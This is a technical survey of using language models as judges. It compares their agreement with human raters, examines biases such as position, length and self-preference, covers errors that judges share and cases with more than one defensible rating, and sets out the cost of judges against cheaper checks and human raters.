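*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, measured how far judges' scores were from experts' scores. It used the normalized mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two scores, adjusted for the length of the scale. An error of 0 is a perfect match. The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, smaller versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

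The report's main finding is that judges with a simple prompt had errors 9 to 25 percentage points lower than weaker judges. GPT-4.1's errors were between 0.038 and 0.134.

| Task | Expert labels | GPT-4.1 | Nonexperts | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 school essays | Two or three raters per essay | 0.134 | 0.159 | 0.286 |
| 48 biology answers | Three biologists per answer | 0.120 | 0.187 | – |
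| 70 logs of agents ordering DNA | One biologist per log | 0.038 | – | 0.129 |
| 596 responses to harmful requests | Three raters per response | 0.098 | – | 0.346 |

The weaker judges were GPT-4.1 nano, used for the agents' logs, and two versions of Prometheus, used for the essays and harmful requests. Prometheus is an older model fine-tuned for judging.

On the essays, GPT-4.1 was typically off by 0.7 or 0.8 of a point on a six-point scale. It was closer to the experts than the nonexperts were, but there were only three nonexperts per task. In the most cautious analysis, this advantage was still statistically significant for the essays but not for the biology answers. A judge may therefore be able to replace a rater who lacks relevant training. The study doesn't show that a judge can replace an expert, because Dev and colleagues did not measure individual experts' errors in the same way.

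The measure also makes no correction for chance. If most responses deserve the same score, a judge that always gives that score will have a low error. On the agents' logs, four different judges all had an error of exactly 0.188 after automatic prompt optimization, which suggests that they gave nearly every log the same score. GPT-4.1's error of 0.038 is still far better, but an error of 0.188 on that task is weaker evidence of agreement with human raters than it appears.

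The simple prompt contained the whole rubric and asked for one score. Splitting the rubric for harmful responses into weighted criteria raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.235. Huynh and colleagues also found that adding up separate verdicts can lower agreement with people's overall scores. The biology answers were a partial exception, because their rubrics were already lists of up to 22 required items. Checking each item separately reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 but raised GPT-4.1's slightly, from 0.120 to 0.144. Smaller judges seem to have more trouble applying many requirements at once.

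### Judges in safety evaluations

The harmful requests in the RAND report come from HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether models will help with things like cybercrime or harassment. Three people had each marked whether a response carried out the harmful request, and Dev and colleagues added their votes into a score from 0 to 3. GPT-4.1's error of 0.098 is about 0.3 of a vote. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned to evaluate responses, was off by about one vote on average, so training a model to judge doesn't guarantee that it judges safety well.

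Behavior that unfolds over a conversation is harder to score than a clear refusal, which a judge can probably recognize easily. Anthropic's Bloom (2025) is an open-source tool that generates conversations to test a model for a chosen behavior, such as flattering the user, and has a judge score them. Its developers labeled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could plausibly be from 0.75 to 0.92. A high correlation also doesn't show that the judge and people would set the same threshold for unacceptable behavior.

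Agreement with human raters varies widely for the safety judges described earlier, from 98.8% on bias labels to kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 on responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Most such checks use a few dozen to a few hundred responses, and dangerous responses may be rare in these samples, so estimates of the judge's specificity may be very uncertain.

### What separates high from low agreement

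The table below shows the main results. The measures differ between rows, so each judge is best compared with the human raters in the same row.

| Task | Judge and year of study | Human labels | Judge and people | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences (Norman and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Experts' votes | 84.9% without ties; kappa 0.51 | 81% without ties; kappa about 0.45 (2023) |
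| Criteria for research reports (Peng and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Two groups, disagreements settled | Balanced accuracy 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Criteria for coding records (Peng and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, 2026 | Two groups, disagreements settled | Balanced accuracy 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Criteria for legal answers (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-27B, 2026 | Three legal experts | 79.4%; kappa 0.59 | – |
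| School essays (Dev and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, 2026 | Expert raters | Error 0.134 | Error 0.159 (nonexperts) |
| Biology answers (Dev and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, 2026 | Three biologists | Error 0.120 | Error 0.187 (nonexperts) |
| Harmful responses (Dev and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, 2026 | Three raters | Error 0.098 | – |
| Diet advice (Szymanski and colleagues) | GPT-4, 2024 | Ten dietitians | 68% | 75% |
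| Mental health advice (Szymanski and colleagues) | GPT-4, 2024 | Ten psychologists | 64% | 72% |

Agreement is highest when the rater can point to something in the response that settles the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in the first two rows. If its errors on research reports were equally common in both directions, its balanced accuracy of 94.7% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.89, compared with 0.51 for chat preferences. Part of the difference may come from its settings, because it could reason at length in the RuVerBench test but not in the MT-Bench one. But human raters also agree more on RuVerBench's criteria, with a kappa of 0.81, than on chat preferences, where it is about 0.45.

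Long records seem to make judging harder, especially for weaker judges. GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy was only 2 points lower on coding records than on the much shorter research reports, while Qwen3.5-27B's was 16 points lower. Length may not be the only cause, because the coding criteria were also different and one group of people did worse on them too. The agents' logs in the RAND report could run to tens of thousands of tokens, yet GPT-4.1 had its lowest error there. The rubric for those logs measured how far the agent got in ordering the DNA, which a judge can probably tell from a few key steps, so a record's length may matter less than how widely the evidence is spread through it.

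Disagreement among people limits how often a judge can agree with them, but it doesn't explain every shortfall. When a judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, as on MT-Bench, a stronger model will probably not raise agreement much, and the developer would do better to clarify what the raters should look for. The dietitians and psychologists agreed with one another 7 or 8 points more often than GPT-4 agreed with them, even when GPT-4 was told to act as an expert. They shared some standard that the judge lacked, and a better rubric or a more knowledgeable model might supply it.

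## Why do judges and human raters disagree?

A judge sometimes disagrees with human raters because it lacks a document or fact that they had. Once it has the same information, four other causes of disagreement remain, and each needs a different test.

| Cause | Test | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Run the same prompt several times | The verdict changes from run to run |
| Systematic bias | Change something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses | Verdicts shift in one direction |
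| Errors that judges share | Add judges from other companies | The judges agree with one another but not with people |
| Disagreement among people | Have several people rate the same response | The people split too |

Suppose the online shop's judge and raters disagree on 14 of 100 answers. The developers run the judge five times on each of the 14, and its verdict changes on 3. They ask two more people to rate the other 11, and the people split on 4. On the remaining 7, the judge gives the same verdict every time and all the people disagree with it. A judge from another company makes the same mistake on 5 of these, so switching to it would fix at most 2 of the 7. In practice, one disagreement can have several causes. The developers should also rerun some answers on which the judge and the raters agreed, because an unstable judge sometimes agrees by luck.

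### Random variation

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from the verdict it gave most often.

Only 2.9% of verdicts differed on 14 of the tasks, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. The worst case was 56%; a rate above 50% was possible because the judge could also call a tie. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the average from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining variation probably comes from rounding differences in how the provider's computers run the model.

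These figures are probably higher than a typical developer would see. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality (the judges gave them averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10) and shuffled their order between runs, so position rather than chance may have caused some of the changes.

Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the judge's verdicts more consistent, but each extra run helps less. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A vote of about 3 runs matched it 90% of the time, and a vote of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. Yagubyan describes the minority verdicts as incorrect, but no human rated these answers, so the majority verdict could equally be the wrong one.

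Pointwise scores vary too. A single score on the 10-point scale had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times the average gap between the two answers (0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other). An 8 and a 9 from single runs are therefore very weak evidence that one answer is better.

Newer judges are fairly repeatable at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges three to five times on the same items and measured how well each agreed with itself, where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

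### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. To test for it, the developer runs every comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders. A judge without position bias picks the first response half the time overall, since each response comes first once.

Norman and colleagues measured how far 21 judges departed from one half on MT-Bench. The table shows eight of them.

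| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.013 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

Ignoring ties, a bias of 0.192 means that Qwen 3 8B chose its favored position about 69% of the time. Because every pair appeared in both orders, its verdict must have depended on position for at least 38% of the pairs. GPT-5.4 was more biased than the smaller model in its family, so a developer can't assume that the stronger model has less position bias.

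Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable of the 16 judges, with a score of 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and had the second-highest position bias. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, because one that always favors the first response will give the same verdict whenever the responses appear in the same order. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend checking that position bias is below 0.10 before treating a repeatability above 0.95 as a good sign.

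A judge can have almost no overall position bias and still give many verdicts that depend on the order of the responses. If it favors whichever response comes first on 10% of pairs and whichever comes second on another 10%, the two biases cancel out, even though order decided a fifth of its verdicts. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order, is therefore also worth reporting. The median judge's flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, while the rate fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench. Order may matter most when a judge can't tell which response is correct.

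Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders of the responses removes position bias from the win rate. A pair whose verdict flips with the order counts as half a win for each side, so it doesn't help show which side is better. A judge with a high flip rate therefore needs more test questions.

### Length bias

A judge has a length bias if it favors longer responses more than their quality justifies. Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all of them. They contrast this with research from around 2023, in which length and style accounted for 20–40% of the variance.

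The two sets of figures are in different units. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it explains, so the largest correlation in the audit, GPT-4o-mini's 0.0103, explains about 0.01%. Better models alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop, and the earlier studies probably measured something different. Norman and colleagues used only one prompt for comparing responses and caution that other rubrics could give other results.

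Longer responses are sometimes better, so a correlation of zero between a judge's scores and response length isn't necessarily the right target. In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, human scores had a correlation of 0.159 with length. A judge that matched those raters perfectly would have the same correlation.

Comparing how often a judge and people choose the longer response is a more informative way to measure length bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, made this comparison for twelve judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On average, the judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time. On ten of twelve criteria, most of the judges favored longer responses more than people did. Length bias therefore persists, though its size seems to depend on the task and the criterion.

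Judges can also be gamed, so a high score may reflect a response written to please the judge rather than a good one.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own responses, or those of related models, more than their quality justifies. It is easy to confuse with other effects, such as position bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote every "response A" in Yagubyan's 29 tasks and, as the judge, preferred it on 21 of them, so the result could reflect self-preference, position bias or both.

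*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tests whether a judge favors its own responses by comparing its scores for them with trusted "gold" judgments of the same responses. Comparing them with the judge's scores for other responses would not separate bias from quality, since a strong model may give its own responses high scores because they are good.

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it to tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by checking how often the judge chooses a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. It counts self-preference only to the extent that the judge chooses its own wrong answers more often than that. *PRIMEAPE* subtracts both the human preference for a model's responses and the extra preference shown by unrelated judges.

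*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with its average rank from other judges. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality can't explain a gap between them. But the gap alone doesn't show whether the model overrates its own answer or the other judges underrate it.

Three recent studies that tried to separate self-preference from quality found little or none:

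- In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other judge also rated those selections highly. After the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave inflated ratings, no positive self-preference remained.
- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often a judge preferred its own model family with how often other judges preferred that family. The difference was +3.8 points for a Gemma judge, +2.6 for a Llama judge and −2.8 for a Qwen judge.
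- Mukherjee and colleagues found no detectable family preference in ratings of health advice, after adjusting for the difficulty of each question and for human ratings.

Self-preference varies between judges, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every judge's scores. When a comparison includes the judge's own model, the simplest precaution is to repeat the comparison with a judge from another model family and see whether the ranking changes.

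### Errors that judges share

In Tiwari's study, neither chance nor disagreement among people can explain the judges' errors. Nine people scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, and two small judges run locally, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored each response three times. The average correlation between two people was 0.967, which is very high for open-ended responses.

Llama gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of responses, and Qwen on 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. Both scored responses too high, by an average of 23 points for Llama and 9.5 for Qwen. Their scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, so they probably made some of the same errors.

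The judges were small, old models, and the responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, so we can learn little about current systems from the exact correlations. But the study shows why checking that a judge gives repeatable ratings can't replace comparing those ratings with people's.

Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern with larger judges on answers in Indian languages, but it depended on the rubric. When rating whether answers contained hallucinations (made-up claims), two judges had a correlation of 0.349, close to the 0.364 between two people. The correlation between a judge and a person was only 0.239, or 66% of the correlation between two people. That percentage was 58% for linguistic acceptability and 88% for task quality, which covers requirements a rater can verify.

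The gap was even wider when judges chose the better of two answers to health questions. Kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. The data do not show how well people agreed with one another on this task, so part of that gap may come from inconsistent human labels.

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the ones they share. The earlier formula for comparing a judge with the average of several raters also works for a panel of judges, if you replace the correlation between raters with the correlation between judges. The more the judges agree with one another, the less a panel adds. The table shows how well panels from the study by Mukherjee and colleagues matched the average of two human raters, and how well a third rater matched it. The correlations are converted from the angles reported in the study.

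| Rubric | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

A panel of two judges was enough to match one person on task quality, but a panel of five was not enough on the other two rubrics. This comparison favors the panel, because an average of five people would also do better than one person.

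Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of these judges, however large, would match a person on linguistic acceptability or hallucinations. This conclusion is less certain because they extrapolate from only five judges. The formula for averages puts a panel's ceiling at about 0.42 for linguistic acceptability, but at 0.49 for hallucinations, which is higher than one person's 0.44.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. On the health questions, the two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies.

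Even a unanimous panel can be wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) compared panels' majority verdicts with the correct labels on five benchmarks and found the verdicts wrong on 19% to 37% of items. On Chatbot Arena, a panel of 17 judges was wrong on 34%, though the "correct" label there is one person's preference, which another person might not share.

Without using human labels, Ba and colleagues estimate which verdicts are risky. Their risk score rises when the panel of judges is uncertain, when one judge's confidence doesn't fit the other judges' verdicts, or when changing the order of the responses or the rubric changes the judges' probabilities. In one Chatbot Arena example, all the judges chose the response that the human had rejected, but their probabilities were unusually sensitive to the order.

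Keeping only the less risky half of the verdicts lowered the error rate from 34% to 20% on Chatbot Arena and from 23% to 6% on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions. But an error that every judge makes confidently, whichever response comes first and under every rubric, would still be rated low-risk.

According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google also recommends having at least two different models judge the same output. Comparing their scores can help a team notice when a judge has started to drift, but agreement between them is much less useful as evidence that the scores are right. Han and Kim rewrote contested rubric clauses and found that raising agreement doesn't necessarily make the scores more accurate.

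### Experts and crowdworkers

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) compared two judges with two groups of people on SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The judges were Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters.

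The table shows Krippendorff's alpha with the experts' median rating. The last column compares each expert with the other two and averages the results.

| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowdworkers' median | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 | 0.57 |

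Both judges matched the experts far better than the crowdworkers did on everything except fluency. They also appear to match the experts better than an individual expert does on relevance, but their target was slightly easier because they were compared with the median of three experts rather than two.

The crowdworkers seem to have rated their overall impression under each of the four criteria. The average alpha between their ratings on different criteria was 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the experts. The judges' averages were close to the experts' (0.10 and 0.06), although the judges grouped the criteria differently. This may explain why Narayanan's judge matched the experts but not the crowdworkers.

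The judges did better on fluency than their exact agreement with the experts suggests. The experts' median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, so a judge that always gave a 5 would have matched it that often. Gemma matched it on 13% of summaries and Qwen on 25%, and when they missed, they usually scored lower. Their unrounded scores still ranked the summaries somewhat as the experts did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen.

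One likely reason is capitalization. The summaries in SummEval are all lowercase, and the judges' rubric penalized formatting problems and capitalization errors. The experts apparently ignored the lowercase, while the judges may have applied the rubric literally.

Haldar and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict the experts' ratings from each judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt. Its fluency predictions had an alpha of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen on summaries not used in training. At least some of the information needed to match the experts was therefore in the judges' activations but missing from their scores.

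### More than one defensible rating

People can also disagree because an item has no single right rating. One of the shop's raters may think "shipping charges may apply" addresses the cost of return shipping, and another may think it is too vague. If both readings are reasonable, the majority label depends partly on who rated the answer.

This can lead developers to choose the wrong judge. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have one correct verdict, and either verdict is defensible for the other 40.

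| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear answers | 50 | 57 |
| Matches the majority label on the 40 contested answers | 32 | 20 |
| Agreement with the majority labels | 82% | 77% |
| Agreement when any defensible verdict counts | 90% | 97% |

Ordinary validation can pick a judge that happens to resolve contested cases as the raters did over one that makes far fewer real mistakes. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

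Developers can reduce the problem by asking raters to mark every verdict they would accept, not just their favorite. If most raters accept both verdicts, the judge can choose either without error. If each rater accepts only one verdict and their choices differ, the raters really disagree, and the shop has to decide which standard it wants.

### Are human ratings the right standard?

A judge can match its raters and still fail to measure quality if the raters' labels are flawed. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers adopted judges before properly checking what the judges measure. They distinguish reliability, which random errors reduce, from validity, which systematic errors reduce. Researchers usually defend a judge's validity by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings, but this correlation supports validity only if the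 human ratings are valid.

Judges and human raters may disagree because they are not always given the same task. Chehbouni and colleagues cite reviews of human evaluation that found vague instructions and missing definitions. They also compared how three papers asked judges to rate fluency on SummEval. One paper wrote its own definition and used a 3-point scale. Another used SummEval's definition but called poor fluency "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third gave no definition. SummEval's human raters had scored five summaries side by side, while the judges scored summaries singly or in pairs.

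The negative fluency scores that Haldar and colleagues found may come from a mismatch of this kind. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, the original instructions asked whether sentences were "well-written and grammatically correct" and did not mention capitalization. The judges may have marked sentences down for capitalization, which the experts were not asked to rate.

A developer could reply that a judge only has to match the human raters it replaces. If the developer would otherwise act on the raters' verdicts, a judge that gives the same verdicts will lead to the same decisions, however imperfect the raters are. On this view, it would be unfair to reject the judge for failing a standard that the raters don't meet either.

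This is a strong reply when the developers have chosen the right raters and the judge will see the same kinds of responses those raters saw. It wouldn't justify matching SummEval's crowdworkers, whose ratings barely distinguish coherence from fluency. It is also weaker when developers use the judge's scores to train another model. Training can push that model toward responses unlike any the raters saw, and a bias that hardly affected agreement in the original test could then have a much larger effect.

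## What does a judge cost compared with cheaper checks and with people?

The table lists the main ways to rate responses, from one line of code to a human specialist, in rough order of cost. The costs for judges are for one call with a 2,000-token prompt at late 2026 prices, excluding output.

| Check | Cost per response | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or format check | Almost nothing | A required word, date or layout | The same fact in other words, or a false claim beside the right date |
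| Tests on code | Almost nothing | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Untested inputs, unreadable code, unsafe steps along the way |
| Overlap or embedding score | Almost nothing | Little resemblance to a reference | One wrong number in a similar answer |
| Trained classifier or reward model | A small fraction of a cent | Patterns in its training labels | New policies and new kinds of failure |
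| Small judge | 0.04 cents | Clear criteria in short texts | Evidence scattered through long records |
| Frontier judge (one of the strongest models) | 1.6 cents | Most clear criteria | Facts outside its prompt and training |
| Frontier judge with tools | About 16 cents | Facts it can look up or test | Anything its tools can't reach |
| Person | About $2 to $10, more for specialists | Problems nobody wrote down | Details in long records |

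### What the cheapest checks can do

Exact matching works when a correct answer has only one form, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In free text, it rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. If the online shop searches for "October 10, 2026", it fails an answer containing "10/10/2026" and passes one that reads "The deadline was October 10, 2026, but we'll accept the return anyway."

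Tests run a program on inputs with known outputs, so they directly measure whether it works in those cases, but they give little information about how an agent produced the program. For RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues used full records of coding agents' work, partly because tests of the finished code can miss unsafe behavior.

Overlap scores such as BLEU compare wording and embedding scores such as BERTScore compare meaning, but both would probably rate "until October 10" and "until November 10" as nearly identical. Embedding scores also have no natural cut-off. Dev and colleagues used one to discard near-duplicates from artificial test data and had to set the cut-off by hand for each benchmark, from 0.925 for essays to 0.9999 for agents' logs.

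A classifier learns from examples that people have labeled how to label new ones. A reward model similarly learns to score each response by how much people would like it. With enough labels, even a small classifier can beat a judge, as RoBERTa did on the chemistry answers. But a new returns policy may require new labels and retraining.

Many quality criteria don't fit a simple check. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim asked an editor model to match 75 criteria to four programs, which looked for repetition, cut-off endings, stray formatting and word overlap with a source. The model matched none of the criteria to a program. But four programs is a short list, and a developer who writes checks for a particular product will probably find more criteria that code can check.

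### When the cheap check is more accurate

A program is usually more accurate than a judge when the criterion has an exact definition and the program can read everything it depends on. Some of the mistakes that Peng and colleagues found in strong judges' verdicts are of this kind:

- A coding agent had to read a file before editing it. It created a file and edited it without reading it in between, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed this, treating the new file as already known. A program could check the order of the tool calls.
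- An agent had to write to the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. A language detector would have caught this.
- A research report had to stay within 2019–2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked at the report's stated period and missed older evidence in the text. A program could list every year outside the range, although a person or a judge would still need to decide which ones mattered.

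For the headphones question, a program can add 30 days to the delivery date in the order record and get October 10. Finding the deadline in the bot's answer is harder because customers' questions and the bot's wording vary. A small model could extract that date, and the program could compare it with the correct one.

### The cost formula

The input cost of a judge is

$$\text{cost} = \text{responses} \times \text{criteria} \times \text{runs} \times \text{tokens per call} \times \text{price per token}$$

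Suppose the shop rates 1,000 responses on 10 criteria, once each, with 2,000 input tokens per call and a price of $2 per million tokens. Making a separate call for each criterion uses 20 million tokens and costs $40. Covering all ten criteria in one call per response uses about 2 million tokens and costs about $4.

In late 2026, a mid-range model typically costs $2 per million input tokens. Anthropic's price list implies input prices of $2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, $4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $8 for Claude Fable 5.2. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 Terra has cost $2 and GPT-5.6 Luna $0.20 since July 30, 2026. At these prices, the $40 job would cost $4 with Luna and $160 with Fable 5.2.

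OpenAI bills output separately from input, and for Terra it charges $12 per million output tokens, six times the input price. If each of the 10,000 verdicts comes with a 100-token explanation, the explanations add $12. If the judge also generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, that adds another $120, three times the cost of the input. Putting all ten criteria in one call cuts the input cost by nine tenths but doesn't shorten the ten explanations, so the total with explanations falls from $52 to $16.

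A strict limit on output length can waste money by cutting off the judge before it gives a score. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, limited Gemma 4 26B to 64 tokens per reply, and the model ran out of space before scoring 57 of 150 responses.

The next table shows how the input cost grows with long records and repeated votes, still at $2 per million tokens.

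| 1,000 responses, 10 criteria | 2,000 tokens per call | 50,000 tokens per call |
|---|---|---|
| One call for all criteria | $4 | $100 |
| One call per criterion | $40 | $1,000 |
| One call per criterion, three votes | $120 | $3,000 |
| One call per criterion, five votes | $200 | $5,000 |

A pairwise prompt is longer because it contains two responses, and running each comparison in both orders doubles the cost. A judge with tools may have to process its whole prompt again at every step. If the prompt starts at 2,000 tokens and each of four lookups adds 1,000, the five calls use 20,000 input tokens, ten times as many as a single call with no lookups.

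### Several criteria in one call

Putting several criteria in one call is often called batching. Peng and colleagues tested it with six judges on a fifth of RuVerBench. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with one criterion per call.

| Criteria per call | Calls saved | Research reports, average of six judges | Coding records, Kimi K2.6 | Coding records, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Coding records, GLM-5.1 |
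|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −1.0 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 |
| 3 | 67% | −3.5 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 |
| 4 | 75% | −0.9 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 |
| 5 | 80% | – | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 |

On research reports, batching saved money with little loss of accuracy, and Qwen3.5-27B even improved slightly. On coding records, batching greatly reduced accuracy. Kimi K2.6 scored 84.3 on the full set of coding records with separate calls, so a loss of 31 points would leave it barely better than guessing.

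The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. A fifth of the coding records probably contains only about 30 failures, spread over four kinds of criterion, so one extra missed failure can lower the overall score by nearly 2 points. But all six judges lost accuracy on coding records when each call covered four or five criteria. Peng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the judge has to make several decisions from evidence scattered across the same long record. That may also be why Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models*, which used other kinds of material, reached the same main conclusions with separate and combined calls.

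Prompt caching offers most of the savings without combining the criteria. The provider stores the beginning of a prompt, and later calls that start with the same text can reuse it at a discount. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. For Sonnet 5.5, each reuse then costs 5% of the normal price.

With caching, ten separate calls on one 50,000-token record cost about 17 cents, made up of 12.5 cents to store the text and half a cent for each of nine reuses. The same calls cost $1 without caching, while one combined call costs 10 cents. For 1,000 records, caching reduces the cost of separate calls from $1,000 to $170. The record has to come before the criterion in the prompt because only an identical beginning can be reused.

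### Majority votes

Peng and colleagues also ran the same six judges repeatedly on each item and took the majority verdict. The gains over a single vote are shown below in percentage points of balanced accuracy, averaged over the six judges.

| Votes | Cost | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3× | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| 5 | 5× | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| 7 | 7× | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| 9 | 9× | +0.7 | +1.6 |

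Most of the benefit comes from the first three votes. The judges ran at temperature 1, and voting would probably help less at temperature 0.

If a judge gives the correct verdict on an item with probability $p$, and its runs are independent, a majority of $k$ votes (for odd $k$) is correct with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, whether or not it is right. With $p = 0.8$, three votes raise accuracy to 90% and five raise it to 94%, but with $p = 0.4$, three votes lower it to 35% and five to 32%.

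GPT-OSS-120B shows the second effect. On coding records, it gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. On the items it usually got wrong, about a fifth of the total, a single vote was correct 10.5% of the time and a majority of five only 4.4%.

A stronger judge may be a better use of money than extra votes. Using five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.3 points on coding records. In the main test, with one vote each, GPT-5.4 scored 8.1 points higher than DeepSeek.

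### Small and large judges

Price is a poor predictor of a judge's accuracy. The table shows the April 2026 input prices that Norman and colleagues list, alongside the judges' kappas on two benchmarks.

| Judge | Price per million tokens | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.15 | 0.325 | 0.622 |
| GPT-oss 120B | $0.15 | 0.687 | 0.880 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
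| GPT-4o | $2.50 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 0.875 | 0.879 |

GPT-oss 120B matched Claude Opus 4.6 on RewardBench at 3% of the input price, but Opus was clearly better at recognizing correct answers on JudgeBench. GPT-4o cost as much as GPT-5.4 and did far worse, so a developer who hasn't changed judges for two years may be overpaying for a less accurate one.

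Small judges come closest to large ones on short, clearly defined tasks. In tests by Dev and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini had a slightly lower error than GPT-4.1 on school essays (0.128 against 0.134) at a fifth of the input price, but a higher error on biology answers (0.152 against 0.120). On RuVerBench, Qwen3.5-9B was 3 points behind GPT-5.4 on research reports and 18 points behind on coding records.

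### Speed

A judge's speed hardly matters for a test that runs overnight. Han and Kim's 129,770 requests took about 24 hours and cost $237 at a discounted rate for work that can wait. But if the shop wants to check each answer before the customer sees it, a judge that takes nine seconds is too slow.

A diffusion language model fills in a whole block of text and refines it over several steps, which can be faster than writing one token after another. Casu and colleagues compared two judges built on the same architecture, DiffusionGemma and the conventional Gemma 4 26B, on a single A100 graphics processor with one request at a time.

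| Task | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Score one response | 1.4 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
| Compare two responses | 1.2 seconds | 6.3 seconds |

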